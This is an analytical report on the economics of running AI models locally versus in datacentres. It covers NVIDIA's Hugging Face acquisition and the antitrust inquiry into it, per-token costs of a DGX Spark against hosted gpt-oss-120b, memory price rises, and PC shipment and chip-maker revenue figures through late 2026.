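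noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that NVIDIA made its promises in a blog post, which is not a contract, and that Hugging Face's software library has the company's own site written in as the default source. A user can point the library to another source, but someone would have to run a copy of the site with millions of models on it, which would be expensive.

Gartner's *First Take* (2026), a note for product managers, warns that data about what companies download would become NVIDIA's asset. That data could be valuable in the PC market, where download counts for MLX and GGUF files would give NVIDIA an early sign of which models Mac and AMD owners are adopting.

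llama.cpp is better protected than the website. Its licence lets anyone copy and continue the code, and Apple, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all have reasons to pay for that if they have to. The more realistic risk is slow neglect. If NVIDIA employs the main developers, it can influence whose chips get attention first without changing a line of the licence. I don't think this is likely soon, since Gerganov's team built its reputation on supporting everyone's hardware, but the promises Huang made concern the platform and don't mention llama.cpp.

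NVIDIA's rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). If NVIDIA's purchase goes through, they will receive part of the money but will depend on NVIDIA for a site that their customers use.

### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. Officials want to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging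 Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

The department is already conducting a broader investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden. It is examining NVIDIA's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and of SchedMD, which develops open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. 鲍 adds in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are asking whether NVIDIA offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip company whose technology NVIDIA has licensed. That question is relevant to Hugging Face because it concerns whether NVIDIA uses its strongest product to win a neighbouring market. NVIDIA also faces an antitrust investigation in France.

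The government might not try to block the deal. As of 29 October, officials were still only asking questions and had not publicly issued a "second request", the formal demand for documents that lengthens a US merger review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

noze compares the purchase to NVIDIA's attempt to buy Arm, the British company whose designs most phone chips use. NVIDIA agreed to that deal in September 2020 and promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, including competitors. Regulators in several countries were not convinced, and NVIDIA gave up in February 2022. The comparison only goes so far, because chip makers can't easily replace Arm's designs, while anyone with enough storage can host a copy of an open-weight model.

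## What a token costs on a PC and in a datacentre

Local AI is sold partly on price, as when Microsoft's Satya Nadella promises "unmetered intelligence". But a PC's owner pays for the tokens in advance, so the cost of each one depends on how many the machine produces before it is replaced.

### One DGX Spark for three years

In October 2025 a DGX Spark cost $3,999 and generated 38.55 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b. Running continuously for three years, it would generate 3.65 billion tokens, at a hardware cost of about $1.10 per million. Few people keep a personal computer that busy. At 5% use, or 72 minutes a day, the hardware cost would be about $22 per million.

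By February 2026 llama.cpp had reached 58.7 tokens a second on the same machine, which would cut the cost per token by a third at the same price. But AMD put the price of a DGX Spark at $4,699 in its May comparison, according to Dilmegani, and by late November the cheapest machine in stock with the same chip cost $7,901. At that price and the newer speed, the hardware costs $1.42 per million tokens if the machine runs constantly and $28 if it runs 5% of the time.

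Electricity adds less to the cost. The chip is rated at 140 W and the machine's power supply at 240 W, so the machine probably draws somewhere near that range. Generating a million tokens takes 4.7 hours and uses 0.7 to 1.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs 12 to 20 cents at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay. An owner who leaves the machine on all day also pays for idle power. If the machine is in use 5% of the time, every 10 W of idle power adds about 16 cents per million tokens.

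Running several requests at once spreads the same hardware cost over more tokens. Chan, Siu and Cheung (2025), in *Benchmarking SGLang (gpt-oss-120b) on NVIDIA Spark (GB10)*, sent a DGX Spark between 1 and 20 simultaneous requests for a 500-word text. Total output rose from 51 to 175 tokens a second. They describe the scaling as linear up to about 12 users, but total output with 12 users was only 2.9 times that with one. Dilmegani reports a later llama.cpp test that reached 262 tokens a second with 32 requests, not counting the time spent reading the prompts. The table assumes that the machine runs nonstop for three years.

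| Requests at once | Total output (tokens/s) | Hardware per million tokens, at $4,699 | Hardware per million tokens, at $7,901 | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7 | $0.85 | $1.42 | $0.12 to $0.20 |
| 20 | 175 | $0.28 | $0.48 | $0.04 to $0.07 |
| 32 | 262 | $0.19 | $0.32 | $0.03 to $0.05 |

Batching requests cuts the cost by up to three-quarters but slows each one to 8 or 9 tokens a second. In the test by Chan and colleagues, the slowest answers took nearly three minutes with 20 users, up from 28 seconds with one. A small office might keep 20 requests going during working hours. A single person would need an agent that starts many helpers at once to do the same.

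### What the same model costs from a host

About 20 companies sell access to gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, so their prices are easy to compare. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* listed the lowest price as $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens. The two hosts charging those prices were slow, generating 11 and 22 tokens a second. The host with the most traffic charged $0.05 and $0.25 and generated 203 tokens a second, more than three times as fast as a DGX Spark.

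A DGX Spark bought at the November price and run nonstop for one user therefore costs almost six times as much per output token as that host, before electricity. At 5% use, it costs more than 100 times as much. Over three years, 5% use produces 278 million output tokens, which the host would charge about $70 for.

Once someone owns the machine, each extra token is nearly free compared with the price of the hardware, which is another thing "unmetered" could mean. But the 12 to 20 cents of electricity is about what the cheaper hosts charge to generate the same tokens, so even someone who was given a DGX Spark would save little or nothing by using it for ordinary questions to this model.

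Hosted prices have fallen while the PC has become more expensive. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenRouter's August 2025 prices for gpt-oss-120b as $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. In the 15 months since, the lowest input price has fallen fivefold and the lowest output price fourfold, though several hosts still charge the old prices. Prices fall faster for buyers who switch to newer models. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Someone who buys a PC to avoid hosting bills pays today's price for three years of tokens, most of which a host would later sell for less.

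### Where a factor of a thousand comes from

SemiAnalysis measured 39,042 tokens a second per chip for gpt-oss-120b on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked datacentre chips, with each user receiving 127 tokens a second. That is about 1,000 times the DGX Spark's 38.55 tokens a second in 2025. SemiAnalysis puts the cost on the GB200 NVL72 at about 1.3 cents per million tokens.

Both figures count input as well as output tokens. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so only about one token in nine is output. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* describes the cost as "normalized by output tokens" in its introduction but labels its chart "Cost per Million Total Tokens". The chart label must be right, because an owner's cost of $1.86 per chip per hour, divided by 39,042 tokens a second, gives the 1.3 cents per million tokens,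 and no chip of this kind writes 39,000 output tokens a second while giving each user 127 tokens a second.

SemiAnalysis also warns that when some chips read prompts and others write answers, it divides the output by the number of chips in only one group, which makes each chip look faster. The B200, a single Blackwell chip, is a better comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* lists it at 44,489 tokens a second when each user gets 50 tokens a second, close to the 38.55 that one person gets from a DGX Spark. The B200's total is 1,154 times the DGX Spark's.

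*AI On-Premises* (Martin, 2025) fills in the steps between the two. Martin, an analyst at the research firm Signal65, ran the same model on one H200, the chip before the B200, with 1 to 128 requests at a time.

| Step | Tokens/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, one user, October 2025 | 38.55 | |
| DGX Spark, one user, February 2026 software | 58.7 | 1.5× |
| H200, one user | 188 | 3.2× |
| H200, 128 users | 3,968 | 21× |
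| B200, about 100 users, output only | about 4,900 | 1.2× |
| B200, input counted as well | 44,489 | 9× |

The tests used different software and prompt lengths, so the size of each step is approximate, but batching is clearly the largest real gain. An H200 reads memory about 18 times as fast as a DGX Spark but generates text only three times as fast for a single user, because one conversation doesn't use its full capacity. With 128 users, it generates 21 times as much text in total, and each user still gets 31 tokens a second. The final ninefold step comes only from a change in what SemiAnalysis counts.

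A DGX Spark doing the SemiAnalysis job would take about 3 seconds to read the 8,000 tokens and 19 to write the 1,000. That is about 400 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing, so the B200 is about 110 times as fast. The B200's owner pays $1.73 an hour, or $45,000 over three years, six to ten times the price of a DGX Spark. Each token therefore costs 13 to 22 times as much on the DGX Spark, assuming that both machines are always busy and the DGX Spark serves one user.

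A host also can't always keep its chips busy, which is one reason even the lowest hosted price, which averages 4.3 cents per million tokens for this mix, is four times SemiAnalysis' cost. Faster service also costs more, because fewer users share each read of the weights. On the older H100, the cost rises from 3.6 cents per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user to 13 cents at 200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*.

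### An agent that works all night

Local AI compares best on cost when a program sends the same long text repeatedly. A host charges for that text at every step, even if at a discount, while a PC can reuse its KV cache for free.

An agent on a DGX Spark completes about 2,000 steps in an eight-hour night. At each step it reads 2,000 new tokens, writes 500 and reuses about 33,000 tokens of earlier conversation. One of the cheapest hosts on OpenRouter charges 1.5 cents per million tokens it has already processed, so the same work would cost about $1.25 there. A faster and more popular host gives no such discount and would charge about $3.70. Electricity for the DGX Spark costs 20 to 35 cents for the night, so in this case the owner saves money on each extra step.

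Spread over every night for three years, the hardware adds $4.30 a night at the May price and $7.20 at the November price, so the hosts remain cheaper. If the agent works around the clock, the hardware cost per eight hours drops to between $1.40 and $2.40, and the local machine and the hosts cost about the same. Few people have that much work for an agent, and those who do might also want a better model than this one.

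### How far local models trail the best hosted ones

All these comparisons use the same model on the PC and in the datacentre, but a hosted service can also offer much better models. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single RTX 5090 match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small open models are more often tuned to particular benchmarks, so they may lag by more in real use.

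*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a newer figure, which covers open-weight models of any size. From January 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Many of these models need several hundred gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary PC has, so an ordinary PC owner should expect a lag of at least four months.

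We can check the older estimate against the scores published with the newer one. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single score, which is 150.0 for GPT-5 and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had both passed that score in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months, within the range that Epoch AI gave a year earlier.

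The same table shows that gpt-oss-120b is now a weak choice. It scores 140.8, about the same as o3-mini, which OpenAI released six months before it, and the newer Qwen model beats it with less than a third of the parameters. It can answer questions but is a poor agent. According to the benchmark results on OpenRouter's page, it answers 78% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, but solves only 34% of the software problems in SWE-bench and 26% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

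PC owners can expect to run a better model every few months at no extra cost, although hosted models keep improving too. *The Hardware Stood Still* (ailocal) reports a calculation by Hugging Face's Delangue that, between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open model fitting in a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on one benchmark index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Models at that level usually need far more than 128 GB, so most people who use them will also use a host.

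### How many questions a local model can answer

Benchmark questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tried to measure how much everyday use local models could take over. They collected about 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 exam-style questions from two benchmarks, and gave them to more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, including gpt-oss-120b. They report that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries.

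That number counts a query as answered if any of the models got it right, so it describes a user who has more than 20 models installed and always knows which one to ask. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, managed 71%. Having many attempts also inflates the score on multiple-choice questions. One of the exam sets offers ten answers per question, and 20 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this selection effect, which explains why their collection of local models beats the best of three leading hosted models on three of the four sets.

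The paper also gives a lower figure of 80.7%, which it uses when simulating a combined system. This is the average of two shares in one of its tables, which shows that at least one local model could answer 98.4% of the chat prompts and 63.0% of the reasoning questions. A chart elsewhere in the paper puts the reasoning share at 88.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

An AI judge compared each local chat answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. This is easier than matching the best hosted model. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B itself in another. The tests left out prompts that were not in English or were longer than 32,000 characters. The main results cover only single questions, whereas agents work through long chains of steps.

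The increase from year to year is more convincing than the individual percentages, because the method stayed the same. The best local model of 2023 answered 23% of the queries, the best of 2024 answered 49%, and gpt-oss-120b answered 71% in 2025. On the hardest reasoning questions, the share barely rose, from 3.3% to 4.7%.

The study also compared energy use, and the datacentre chip was far more efficient. With one request at a time, NVIDIA's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max. When the B200 handled 64 requests at once, its energy per answer for gpt-oss-120b fell by a factor of almost 20. Together, these results mean that a busy B200 uses about a thirtieth of the energy that the Mac needs for the same answer. The figures exclude the rest of the datacentre, including its cooling, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues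 also warn that people who run agents at home all day could use more energy overall, even if each answer takes less.

### Sharing work between a PC and a datacentre

If a local model can handle the easy questions, a program called a router can keep those on the PC and send only the hard ones to a host. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million queries, split between four small models on M4 Max Macs and Qwen3-235B on datacentre H200 chips. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, which they consider realistic, the system used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. A perfect router would have cut the cost by 74%.

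The 59% saving is a poor guide to costs on a PC. The study priced local answers at what hosts on OpenRouter charged for the same small models, counted the smallest as free, and left out the price of the Macs. The saving comes from using a smaller model for easy questions, which a company can do just as well inside one datacentre. The study itself identifies the smaller models as the most important factor. The simulation also assumes that every wrongly routed question goes to the large model, so no user receives a bad local answer, which a real router can't guarantee.

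Minions, a 2025 system by Narayan and colleagues, splits a single task between a small local model, which reads a long document, and a hosted model, which does the harder reasoning. In the more accurate of its two versions, the hosted model breaks the question into small jobs, the local model runs them on pieces of the document, and the hosted model combines the results. On financial, medical and scientific documents, this cut the hosted bill by a factor of 5.7 while keeping 97.9% of the accuracy of the hosted model alone. The simpler version, in which the two models just exchanged messages, cut the bill 30-fold but kept only 87% of the accuracy.

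These savings are easier to believe than the router's because they come from tokens the hosted model no longer has to read. They also leave out the price of the PC, though the local models were small enough to run on a good laptop, which many users already own. Someone who spends $100 a month on hosted models would save about $82, and at that rate a $3,500 Strix Halo machine would take three and a half years to pay for itself. The case for using local models is therefore strong for people who already have the hardware but weak for people who would buy it just for this.

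### Privacy, offline use, response time and usage limits

Some users run models locally mainly for reasons other than cost. Martin argues that hospitals, banks and governments can use a capable model on their own machines while keeping complete control of their data. That control follows from the design, so it needs no test, but Martin didn't measure how much it is worth or how many organisations would accept a contract with a host instead.

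OpenRouter offers business customers a service that processes gpt-oss-120b requests only in Europe, through Amazon, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. That is four to five times the lowest price anywhere, but it is still cheap for a company that only needs its data to stay in Europe. This suggests that local machines are for people who don't want any other company to see their data.

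Local models also work offline by design, such as on a plane or during an outage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also mention places where connections are unreliable or expensive. These examples don't show how often people need to work offline, and most hosts on OpenRouter's list had been available more than 99% of the time over the previous three days.

Response time favours the PC only for some tasks. The hosts' listed delays ranged from 0.17 to 1.42 seconds, with many around a quarter of a second. A DGX Spark reads about 600 tokens in a quarter of a second, so it can start answering a short question sooner than a typical host, but it needs more than 3 seconds to read 8,000 tokens. It also writes more slowly than most hosts, the fastest of which reached 822 tokens a second. The PC does have an advantage with small models that run constantly, such as those for live captions, where any network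 delay would be noticeable.

Usage limits are a problem for people on fixed-price subscriptions. Cloutier and colleagues note that AI companies have been offering resets of these limits to compete for customers, which would be pointless if few people reached the limits. Epoch AI's brief also reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so the limits could tighten. Customers who pay by the token mostly avoid these limits. A PC is also limited, since a DGX Spark answering one request at a time can write at most about 5 million tokens a day.

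## Memory prices, PC sales and chip makers' revenue to the end of 2026

In late November 2026, the cheapest machine in stock with the DGX Spark's chip cost about twice as much as the DGX Spark had at its launch 13 months earlier. The chip was the same, but memory cost several times as much because datacentre operators were outbidding PC makers for it.

### How datacentre demand reaches the PC buyer

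Nearly every computer uses DRAM as its working memory. Memory makers produce several kinds of it in the same factories: DDR5 for ordinary PCs and servers, LPDDR5X for laptops and large-memory SoCs, GDDR7 for graphics cards, and HBM for datacentre accelerators. When a maker switches production to one kind, it makes less of the others, and a new factory takes years to build. HBM worsens this trade-off because, according to Micron, it needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as DDR5.

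Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took about 90% of DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, based on sales figures in Evertiq (2026).

Datacentre demand for memory used to centre on HBM. *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ*, by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, explains that demand spread as AI companies moved from training models to running them. Cloud providers started buying general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and their orders then covered LPDDR5X and server modules of nearly every size. Strix Halo and the DGX Spark also use LPDDR5X, so the PCs best suited to large models compete directly with datacentres for memory.

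Graphics cards also compete with AI chips for memory. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that AI chips account for most of the growth in demand for GDDR7. Some PC brands are considering the older GDDR6 to save money, but manufacturers are phasing it out.

Personal agents, the main selling point of RTX Spark, are also pushing up memory prices. According to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), cloud providers are buying more memory for the ordinary servers on which agents run. Most people's agents use models in the cloud, so the popularity of agents makes it more expensive to build a PC that could run an agent locally.

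Evertiq reported in June that cloud providers had mostly accepted the price rises, and that other customers had followed to secure their share of the supply. A cloud provider can recover the cost of memory over years of renting out the server, whereas a laptop maker has to recover it from a single sale at a price shoppers will pay. TrendForce found early in 2026 that memory stocks were falling even at the largest PC makers, which had arranged their supplies in advance.

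TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of the big cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. The 2027 figure looks too high, because it would mean that the providers' spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, falls by about 9% that year, while NVIDIA forecasts record sales to them.

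PC chips and datacentre accelerators are also made at the same foundries. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips for AMD, Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. NVIDIA's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That total doesn't separate foundry capacity from memory, and there is much less evidence that foundries held back PC sales in 2026.

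### DRAM prices from late 2025 to the forecasts for 2027

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. The table multiplies the quarterly changes together to show how far prices have moved since the third quarter of 2025. The running total is approximate because the first row covers PC memory and the others cover conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM.

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter | Level (third quarter of 2025 = 1) | Basis |
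|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | about 35% | 1.35 | reported by Wccftech |
| Q1 2026 | 93 to 98% | 2.6 to 2.7 | TrendForce survey |
| Q2 2026 | 58 to 63% | 4.1 to 4.4 | TrendForce forecast |
| Q3 2026 | 13 to 18% | 4.7 to 5.1 | TrendForce estimate |
| Q4 2026 | 10 to 15% | 5.1 to 5.9 | TrendForce forecast |
| Q1 2027 | 5 to 10% | 5.4 to 6.5 | TrendForce forecast |
| Q2 2027 | 3 to 8% | 5.5 to 7.0 | TrendForce forecast |
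| Q3 2027 | 0 to 5% | 5.5 to 7.4 | TrendForce forecast |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to 5% | 5.5 to 7.7 | TrendForce forecast |

The starting figure comes from Wccftech's *Memory & NAND Prices Surged Over 90% In Q1 2026* (2026), which also reports a 76% rise in server memory prices in the same quarter. The forecasts for 2027 come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

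Figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, support the running total. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold, slightly less than the table suggests, possibly because Counterpoint's revenue figure includes HBM, whose price rose more slowly.

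Price forecasts have been unreliable during this shortage. TrendForce first expected DRAM prices to rise 55 to 60% in the first quarter of 2026. By 2 February it had raised its forecast to 90 to 95% (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026), and prices eventually rose even more. For the second quarter, Wccftech cited a forecast of 15 to 20%, about a third of TrendForce's. In July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers were signalling rises of around 30% for the third quarter, about twice what TrendForce later estimated.

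### What the shortage did to large-memory PCs

A machine with 128 GB has eight times the 16 GB of memory that Microsoft required for a Copilot+ PC, so memory prices affect its price far more, as the machines already described show.

| Machine | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Desktop, Strix Halo, 128 GB | $1,999 (2025) | $3,449 (July 2026) | 73% |
| DGX Spark, then the cheapest GB10 machine in stock, 128 GB | $3,999 (October 2025) | $7,901 (November 2026) | 98% |
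| Mac Studio with an Ultra chip, starting price | $3,999 (M3 Ultra, 2025) | $5,499 (M5 Ultra, 2026) | 38% |

The two PCs kept the same chips, but the Mac got a better one. The Mac comparison reflects the cost of that chip as well as the memory shortage, so it shows little about the effect of memory alone.

Makers also offered less memory or storage. NVIDIA introduced a 64 GB version of the GB10 machines, and Microsoft sold Surface computers with 8 GB. Evertiq reports that PC brands have cut storage in mainstream laptops to save money.

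Even at these prices, some large-memory PCs look cheap for the memory they contain. Two 64 GB server modules cost $5,600 to $6,000 in late November, according to ServeTheHome. GMKtec was selling a complete 128 GB Strix Halo computer for $3,649.99. Server modules cost more than the memory chips GMKtec solders to its boards, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. PC makers may still be using memory they bought earlier at lower prices.

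If so, prices could rise further as those stocks run out. 蘇 expects laptop makers to start using more expensive parts in the fourth quarter, and sales to suffer as a result.

Buyers may not gain much by waiting. TrendForce expects smaller price rises in 2027 but no fall. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, which would still leave them several times higher than in 2025. In 2026, memory makers have been delivering the volumes they agreed with PC makers, 蘇 explains, but they are moving capacity to servers and may have less to offer them in 2027. PC makers expect this and are therefore buying heavily now, which keeps prices up. Shops may offer some discounts, according to the research firm IDC, but nothing close to the prices of a year ago.

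### The 8 GB laptop and the 128 GB laptop

At Computex 2026, the Taipei trade show, PC makers presented two kinds of laptop. *The bifurcated laptop landscape of Computex 2026* (Safford, 2026) describes cheap laptops with 8 GB of memory, which compete with Apple's low-cost MacBook Neo, and expensive NVIDIA laptops for running agents. NVIDIA's RTX Spark machines have up to 128 GB.

Most developers who want to build local AI into a program also want it to run on cheap PCs, because those sell in large numbers, but cheap PCs have little memory to spare. An 8 GB laptop might have 4 GB free once Windows and a web browser are running. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight takes up 2.25 GB, which leaves a little room for the conversation. It can summarise an email or tidy a paragraph, but it makes a poor agent. gpt-oss-120b needs about 65 GB, nearly 30 times as much as the smaller model.

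The Copilot+ programme was meant to solve this problem. If every new Windows laptop had 16 GB of memory and a 40-TOPS NPU, developers could write for that specification and wait for older PCs to disappear. Microsoft weakened the plan when it sold its own computers with 8 GB. People often keep a laptop for five years or more, so the 8 GB models of 2026 will limit what developers can assume about users' PCs until about 2031.

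Developers can get around this by shipping a small model that runs everywhere, or by letting a tool such as Foundry Local choose a model to suit each PC, which means testing several models that behave differently. On a Mac, they can use the small model built into the operating system. Sending the work to a datacentre is often easiest, since every customer gets the same quality whatever laptop they own. Personal agents mostly work this way, with a local model as an option for people with the hardware.

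Datacentre demand makes memory expensive, which leads PC makers to sell laptops with too little memory to run good local models. Developers then rely on datacentres, which need more memory as a result. The strength of this feedback loop is hard to estimate, because AI companies would be buying enormous amounts of memory anyway.

### PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026

Four research firms estimated PC shipments for July to September, and all found a fall of more than a fifth from a year earlier.

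| Research firm | PCs shipped | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Omdia | 58.1 million | −21.2% |
| Gartner | 55.4 million | −22.4% |
| Counterpoint | — | −21% |

The figures come from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026), IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026) (which reports Gartner's estimate) and, for Counterpoint, Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC's total is 13% higher than Gartner's, probably because the firms count different kinds of machine, but the two firms report similar rates of decline. According to Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026), which quotes PCMag, the decline was the worst IDC has recorded for a third quarter.

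IDC and Gartner disagree about the cause. IDC blames timing as well as price, because PC makers and shops stocked up early in the year to beat the price rises. That left little demand for the third quarter, and shops now worry about having too much stock. Gartner says excess stock was not the cause. It points to DRAM costs, which were five times as high in the second quarter as a year earlier, and says PC makers put their scarce parts into more expensive models.

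Stocking up must explain some of the fall, since IDC found that shipments had dropped only 3.8% in the second quarter. But this effect should fade as shops sell their stock, and Counterpoint expects the decline to deepen to 27% in the fourth quarter, which fits Gartner's explanation better. IDC forecasts an 11.3% fall for all of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026).

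Apple's shipments fell by less than those of the other five largest PC makers, and Gartner found that Apple gained 1.7 percentage points of market share. Gartner credits Apple's mainstream MacBooks for the gain. Only the expensive Macs have enough memory and bandwidth for large models, so the gain is weak evidence that people are buying Macs for local AI.

### How many of them were "AI PCs"

The share of PCs that count as AI PCs depends on the definition. Canalys's 2024 estimate of about a fifth counted every machine with an NPU. Microsoft's Copilot+ definition also required 40 TOPS and 16 GB of memory. NVIDIA uses the term for PCs with its RTX graphics, so practically any laptop with such a chip qualifies, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*.

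| Computer | Canalys: has an NPU | Microsoft: Copilot+ PC | NVIDIA: RTX AI PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a 45-TOPS NPU and 8 GB | yes | no | no |
| Mac with an Apple chip | yes | no | no |
| Desktop with an RTX 5090 and a CPU without an NPU | no | no | yes |

The desktop is by far the best of these at running a language model that fits in its graphics card's memory, but two of the three definitions exclude it.

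Gartner found that businesses were concentrating their spending on workstations and AI PCs instead of replacing large numbers of ordinary machines, but it gave no figure for this.

### Processor shipments

Shipments of PC processors fell much less than shipments of PCs. *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) found a 6.5% drop in processors. PC shipments fell 20 to 22%, so there were 17 to 20% more processors for each PC shipped than a year earlier.

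PC makers were most likely building up stocks of processors while they waited for affordable memory. If so, they would need fewer processors in the following quarters. The figures also make it unlikely that a shortage of foundry capacity was the main limit on PC sales, since there were more than enough processors.

Server processor shipments rose to 8.13 million in the same quarter. Datacentres are therefore the growing market for AMD and Intel, which make both PC and server processors.

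Shares for each processor maker in this quarter are harder to find. Apple's share of PC shipments rose by 1.7 points, and because every Mac it now sells has an Apple chip, the combined share of PCs with AMD, Intel or Qualcomm chips fell by the same amount. Apple's share of processor shipments probably rose by much less, if at all, because the other makers shipped many more processors than PC makers used.

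### What NVIDIA counts as "edge computing"

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from datacentres and $8.2 billion from a category it calls Edge Computing.

NVIDIA defines this revenue category as devices for "agentic and physical AI", including PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and phone network base stations. PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming* assumes that the consoles are the Nintendo Switch 2, which has an NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA's revenue from devices for AI therefore includes sales of graphics cards and console chips used for playing games.

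NVIDIA introduced its Edge Computing category in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in April 2026. In the quarter a year before its latest results, it still published separate revenue figures. Gaming and AI PCs brought in $4.3 billion, according to TweakTown, and NVIDIA reported $760 million from professional visualisation, which included the first DGX Sparks, and $592 million from cars and robots. These total about $5.65 billion, close to the $5.79 billion that NVIDIA now gives for Edge Computing in that quarter, so PCs and games made up about three-quarters of the category.

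The table uses the recalculated figures from NVIDIA for earlier quarters.

| Quarter ending | Datacentre revenue | Edge Computing revenue | Edge Computing as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $30.8 billion | $4.3 billion | 12.3% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
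| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

NVIDIA's Edge Computing revenue grew 42% in a year when PC shipments fell sharply, but its share of the company's sales shrank in every period shown because datacentre revenue grew much faster. Between July and October, datacentre revenue rose by $18.6 billion, more than twice Edge Computing's revenue for the whole quarter.

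Much of the growth probably came from workstations. *Nvidia quietly drops gaming as a standalone segment in its investor reports*, an article about the April quarter on the gaming site spilled.gg, says that NVIDIA blamed memory prices for weaker gaming sales and said workstation demand had supported the category.

### Client and datacentre revenue at the other makers

Autumn 2025 is a good point to compare the makers because NVIDIA still reported its PC business separately then. The figures for AMD, Apple and Intel are from their own results for the quarter to September 2025, and NVIDIA's quarter ended a month later.

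| Maker | Client revenue | What it covers | Datacentre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $2.8 billion | PC processors (gaming was another $1.3 billion) | $4.3 billion |
| Apple | $8.7 billion | complete Macs | sells no datacentre chips |
| Intel | $8.5 billion | PC processors and related chips | $4.1 billion |
| NVIDIA | $4.3 billion | gaming and AI PCs | $51.2 billion |

Qualcomm includes its PC chips in a broader category for connected devices, so its PC revenue isn't visible.

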